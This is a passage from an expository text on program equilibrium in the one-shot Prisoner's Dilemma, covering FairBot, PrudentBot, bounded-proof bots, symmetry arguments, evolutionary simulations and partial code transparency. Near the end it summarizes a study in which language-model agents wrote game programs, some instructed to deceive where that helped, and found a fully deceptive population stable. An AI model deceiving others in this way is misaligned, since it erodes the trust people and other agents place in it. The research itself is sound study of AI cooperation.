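FairBot gives up $1,000 whenever it meets a constant cooperator, since it proves that its opponent will cooperate and then does the same. PrudentBot is more selective. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

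- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against a constant defector.

A constant cooperator fails PrudentBot's test about the constant defector, so PrudentBot defects against it and collects $1,001,000. FairBot and a copy of PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. Barasz and colleagues prove this, and also that PrudentBot is unexploitable.

The test about the constant defector needs stronger axioms. To show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, so for this test PrudentBot adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which gives the next system up in orthonormal's hierarchy of proof systems.

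Barasz and colleagues prove that a program cannot cooperate with FairBot and defect against a constant cooperator if it bases its moves only on what it can prove about how its opponent will play against it. Suppose that such a program provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates in return. A constant cooperator also provably cooperates, so the program cannot tell the two apart and must cooperate with both or with neither.

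Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to address whether it is fair to exploit a constant cooperator. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it very rarely does, so it formally counts as a constant cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nobody thinks the host should cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends. The example is persuasive for viruses, but if the other player is a person whose welfare matters to the chooser, the payoffs are different and the game may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

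PrudentBot is not dominant either. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector. Any program that defects against the constant defector gets at most $1,000 from TrollBot, while one that gives up $1,000 by cooperating with the constant defector could get $1,001,000 from TrollBot. Unlike Y, TrollBot responds to a program's behavior, not its text, so considering only opponents that respond to behavior doesn't restore dominance. Barasz and colleagues think programs like TrollBot are unlikely to arise naturally, but they did not find a precise sense in which PrudentBot is the best program.

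### What the causal program earns

The next table uses Lewis's payoffs and assumes that no proof search runs out of time. Each row shows what a programmer earns by submitting the program on the left.

| | Constant cooperator | Constant defector | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal program** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **CliqueBot** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
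| **FairBot** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **PrudentBot** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

CliqueBot defects because the causal program's text differs from its own. The causal program won't cooperate, so FairBot and PrudentBot cannot prove that it will, and they defect too. The causal program does well only against the constant cooperator.

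Against these five opponents, PrudentBot never earns less than the causal program and sometimes earns $999,000 more. A causal decision theorist who thinks she might meet FairBot or PrudentBot, and expects no opponents outside the table, should therefore submit PrudentBot. She doesn't need functional decision theory for this, because the source code she submits causally affects her opponent. A similar reason can justify submitting a program that plays a dominated move when an opponent will read it.

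Spiteful opponents could change her mind. If an opponent cooperates with every program except PrudentBot, the causal program earns $1,001,000 against it and PrudentBot only $1,000. Let *f* be her credence that she will meet FairBot or PrudentBot, and *s* her credence that she will meet this spiteful program. PrudentBot's expected lead over the causal program is

$999,000*f* − $1,000,000*s*

She should submit PrudentBot unless she thinks the spiteful program is about as likely as the other two together. PrudentBot seems a safe choice in a tournament whose entrants want to earn money, because the spiteful program earns nothing against the causal program or any other program that can detect that defecting against it is safe.

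### Proofs of limited length

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs, so Andrew Critch studied DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot that checks only proofs of at most *k* symbols. This limit seems to make cooperation between two copies impossible, because the proof each copy needs would probably be too long. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof, within *k* symbols, that the other copy finds a proof within *k* symbols, and so on.

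Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues state it as follows. Suppose a proof system can show, for all large *k*, that a statement about *k* is true if it has a proof of length at most *k*. Then the statement has such a proof once *k* is large enough. For DupocBot, the statement is "DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". A short enough proof would make it true, so by the theorem such a proof exists for every large enough *k*, and both copies cooperate.

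The theorem depends on how long a proof the system needs to verify one of its own proofs. Critch assumed that this length grows in proportion to the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues replace this assumption with a proved bound, a polynomial of degree 16. The polynomial grows much faster, but the argument needs the bound only for proofs that are very short compared with *k*, so the conclusion still holds.

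PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it has to prove that its opponent defects against a constant defector. If the opponent is DupocBot, this means proving that a search through all proofs up to length *k* fails. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the limit. If it can, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy. Otherwise, it defects against both and earns no more from them than the causal program would. DupocBot is therefore safer for a programmer who needs a program that halts. It earns $1,000 less than the causal program against a constant cooperator, but $999,000 more against another DupocBot. If those were the only opponents that mattered, DupocBot would be the better choice whenever other DupocBots were more than 1/999 as likely as constant cooperators.

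Oesterheld asked whether programs that achieve cooperation in different ways also cooperate with each other. He considered FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Every pairing of these four yields mutual cooperation and is a program equilibrium, provided that PrudentBot tolerates the small chance that an ε-grounded opponent will cooperate with a constant defector. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld ignores length limits for simplicity, so the result does not settle the question about the bounded PrudentBot.

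CIMCIC cooperates as soon as it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate." Cooperating makes the "if" part true, so in a sound proof system the opponent must cooperate too. This prevents the spurious case in which the statement is true only because CIMCIC defected.

A program called DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues gave an example in which it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent. If DIMCID found a proof of the statement, it would defect, which would make the statement true because "I cooperate" would be false. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that a short enough proof exists. DIMCID therefore loses the chance of mutual cooperation through the same kind of error that cost the naive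 program $9.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule. It cooperates unless it finds a proof, of length at most *k*, that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when CupodBot plays DupocBot, and Duclaux and colleagues settled the question in 2026 with a symmetry argument.

Their proof system has one symbol for each move. Its only special axiom says that one of the symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which. If someone takes a valid proof and exchanges the two symbols everywhere, including inside the programs that the proof mentions, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The argument then goes as follows:

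1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects against it.
2. Exchanging the two moves turns each of these statements into the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that a defector cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
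4. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With Lewis's payoffs, DupocBot gets $1,001,000 and CupodBot gets nothing, whatever the limit. The same symmetry explains why two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large. Swapping cooperation and defection turns the proof that two DupocBots cooperate into a proof that two CupodBots defect.

The causal program can defect against CupodBot and still get cooperation if the proof that it defects is too long for CupodBot to find, as we saw with an earlier opponent that followed the same rule. A programmer who expected many CupodBots would want to make that proof long, whereas one who submits DupocBot wants other DupocBots to find the proof that it cooperates.

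These arguments are easy to get wrong by hand, as the mistaken example about DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalized the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over two months. Where an outcome depends on the open question about failed searches, the formalization proves what the outcome would be for each possible answer.

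### Which programs survive

Even if a cooperative equilibrium exists, players might not reach it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with eight programs and a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. The eight are two constant programs, DupocBot, CupodBot, and four programs that run their opponents against test programs. One of these four, TitForTatBot, checks what its opponent does against a constant cooperator and then does the same.

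The constant defector earns 3 against two of the eight programs and 0 against the other six, an average of 0.75. The causal program would earn the same once the proof limits were large enough. DupocBot averages 1.875, or 1.625 if the limit turns out to be large enough for proofs that a search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in all of them, and in 955 it shared the population with constant cooperators and TitForTatBot.

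The constant cooperators depend on DupocBot for protection. In a population with two constant cooperators for every DupocBot, a constant defector averages 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2, the same as everyone else. If DupocBot's share fell below one third, the defector would earn more than the others and begin to spread.

Duclaux and colleagues also added two programs. One is the opponent Y from the proof that no program is dominant, and it cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. The other is similar but targets CupodBot. Even then, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. The result still depends on the choice of programs, and eight or ten are a tiny sample of what programmers might submit.

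Language models can now write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked twelve models to read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names and comments were hidden, and 84% when every identifier was a meaningless string. Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play each other, with instructions to maximize their payoff, to do so cooperatively, or to deceive where that helped. Each pairing played ten matches of ten rounds in each of ten independent runs. Before each new match, the agents could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite their own.

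The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate evolution, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable. In a second game, in which players collect colored coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximizers took over. The study is good evidence that language models can understand and write such programs, but weaker evidence that reading code makes them cooperate, because players who meet for ten rounds can reward and punish each other without reading anything. They couldn't do this in the single round that FairBot and the causal program play.

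### When the opponent sees only part of the code

The case against submitting a defector relies on the opponent noticing that the program is a defector. Duclaux and colleagues make this precise with a model in which a program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's text.

Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program the player has submitted, the player could replace it with one that makes any desired move and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomizes over programs, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, because if both players were cooperating, either could switch to a program that looked the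 same but defected, and the opponent would still cooperate. In the extreme case, the opponent sees nothing of the program, so choosing a program amounts to choosing a move, and the original dominance argument applies in full.

Duclaux and colleagues tested versions of the same eight programs at levels of transparency between that case and full transparency. They measured transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Each program also has a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, for example, it cooperates only if it is at least 80% likely that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. The signals made it hard to tell apart either programs that behave alike or programs whose code looks alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

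| Caution | Signal based on behavior | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. Programs that act on moderate evidence can therefore sustain cooperation with fairly little information about each other, but programs that require certainty need complete information.

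The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the length limit. If such proofs do fit, full cooperation still prevails at high transparency. For the more cautious programs, it also occurs in some lower ranges of transparency, but not between them.
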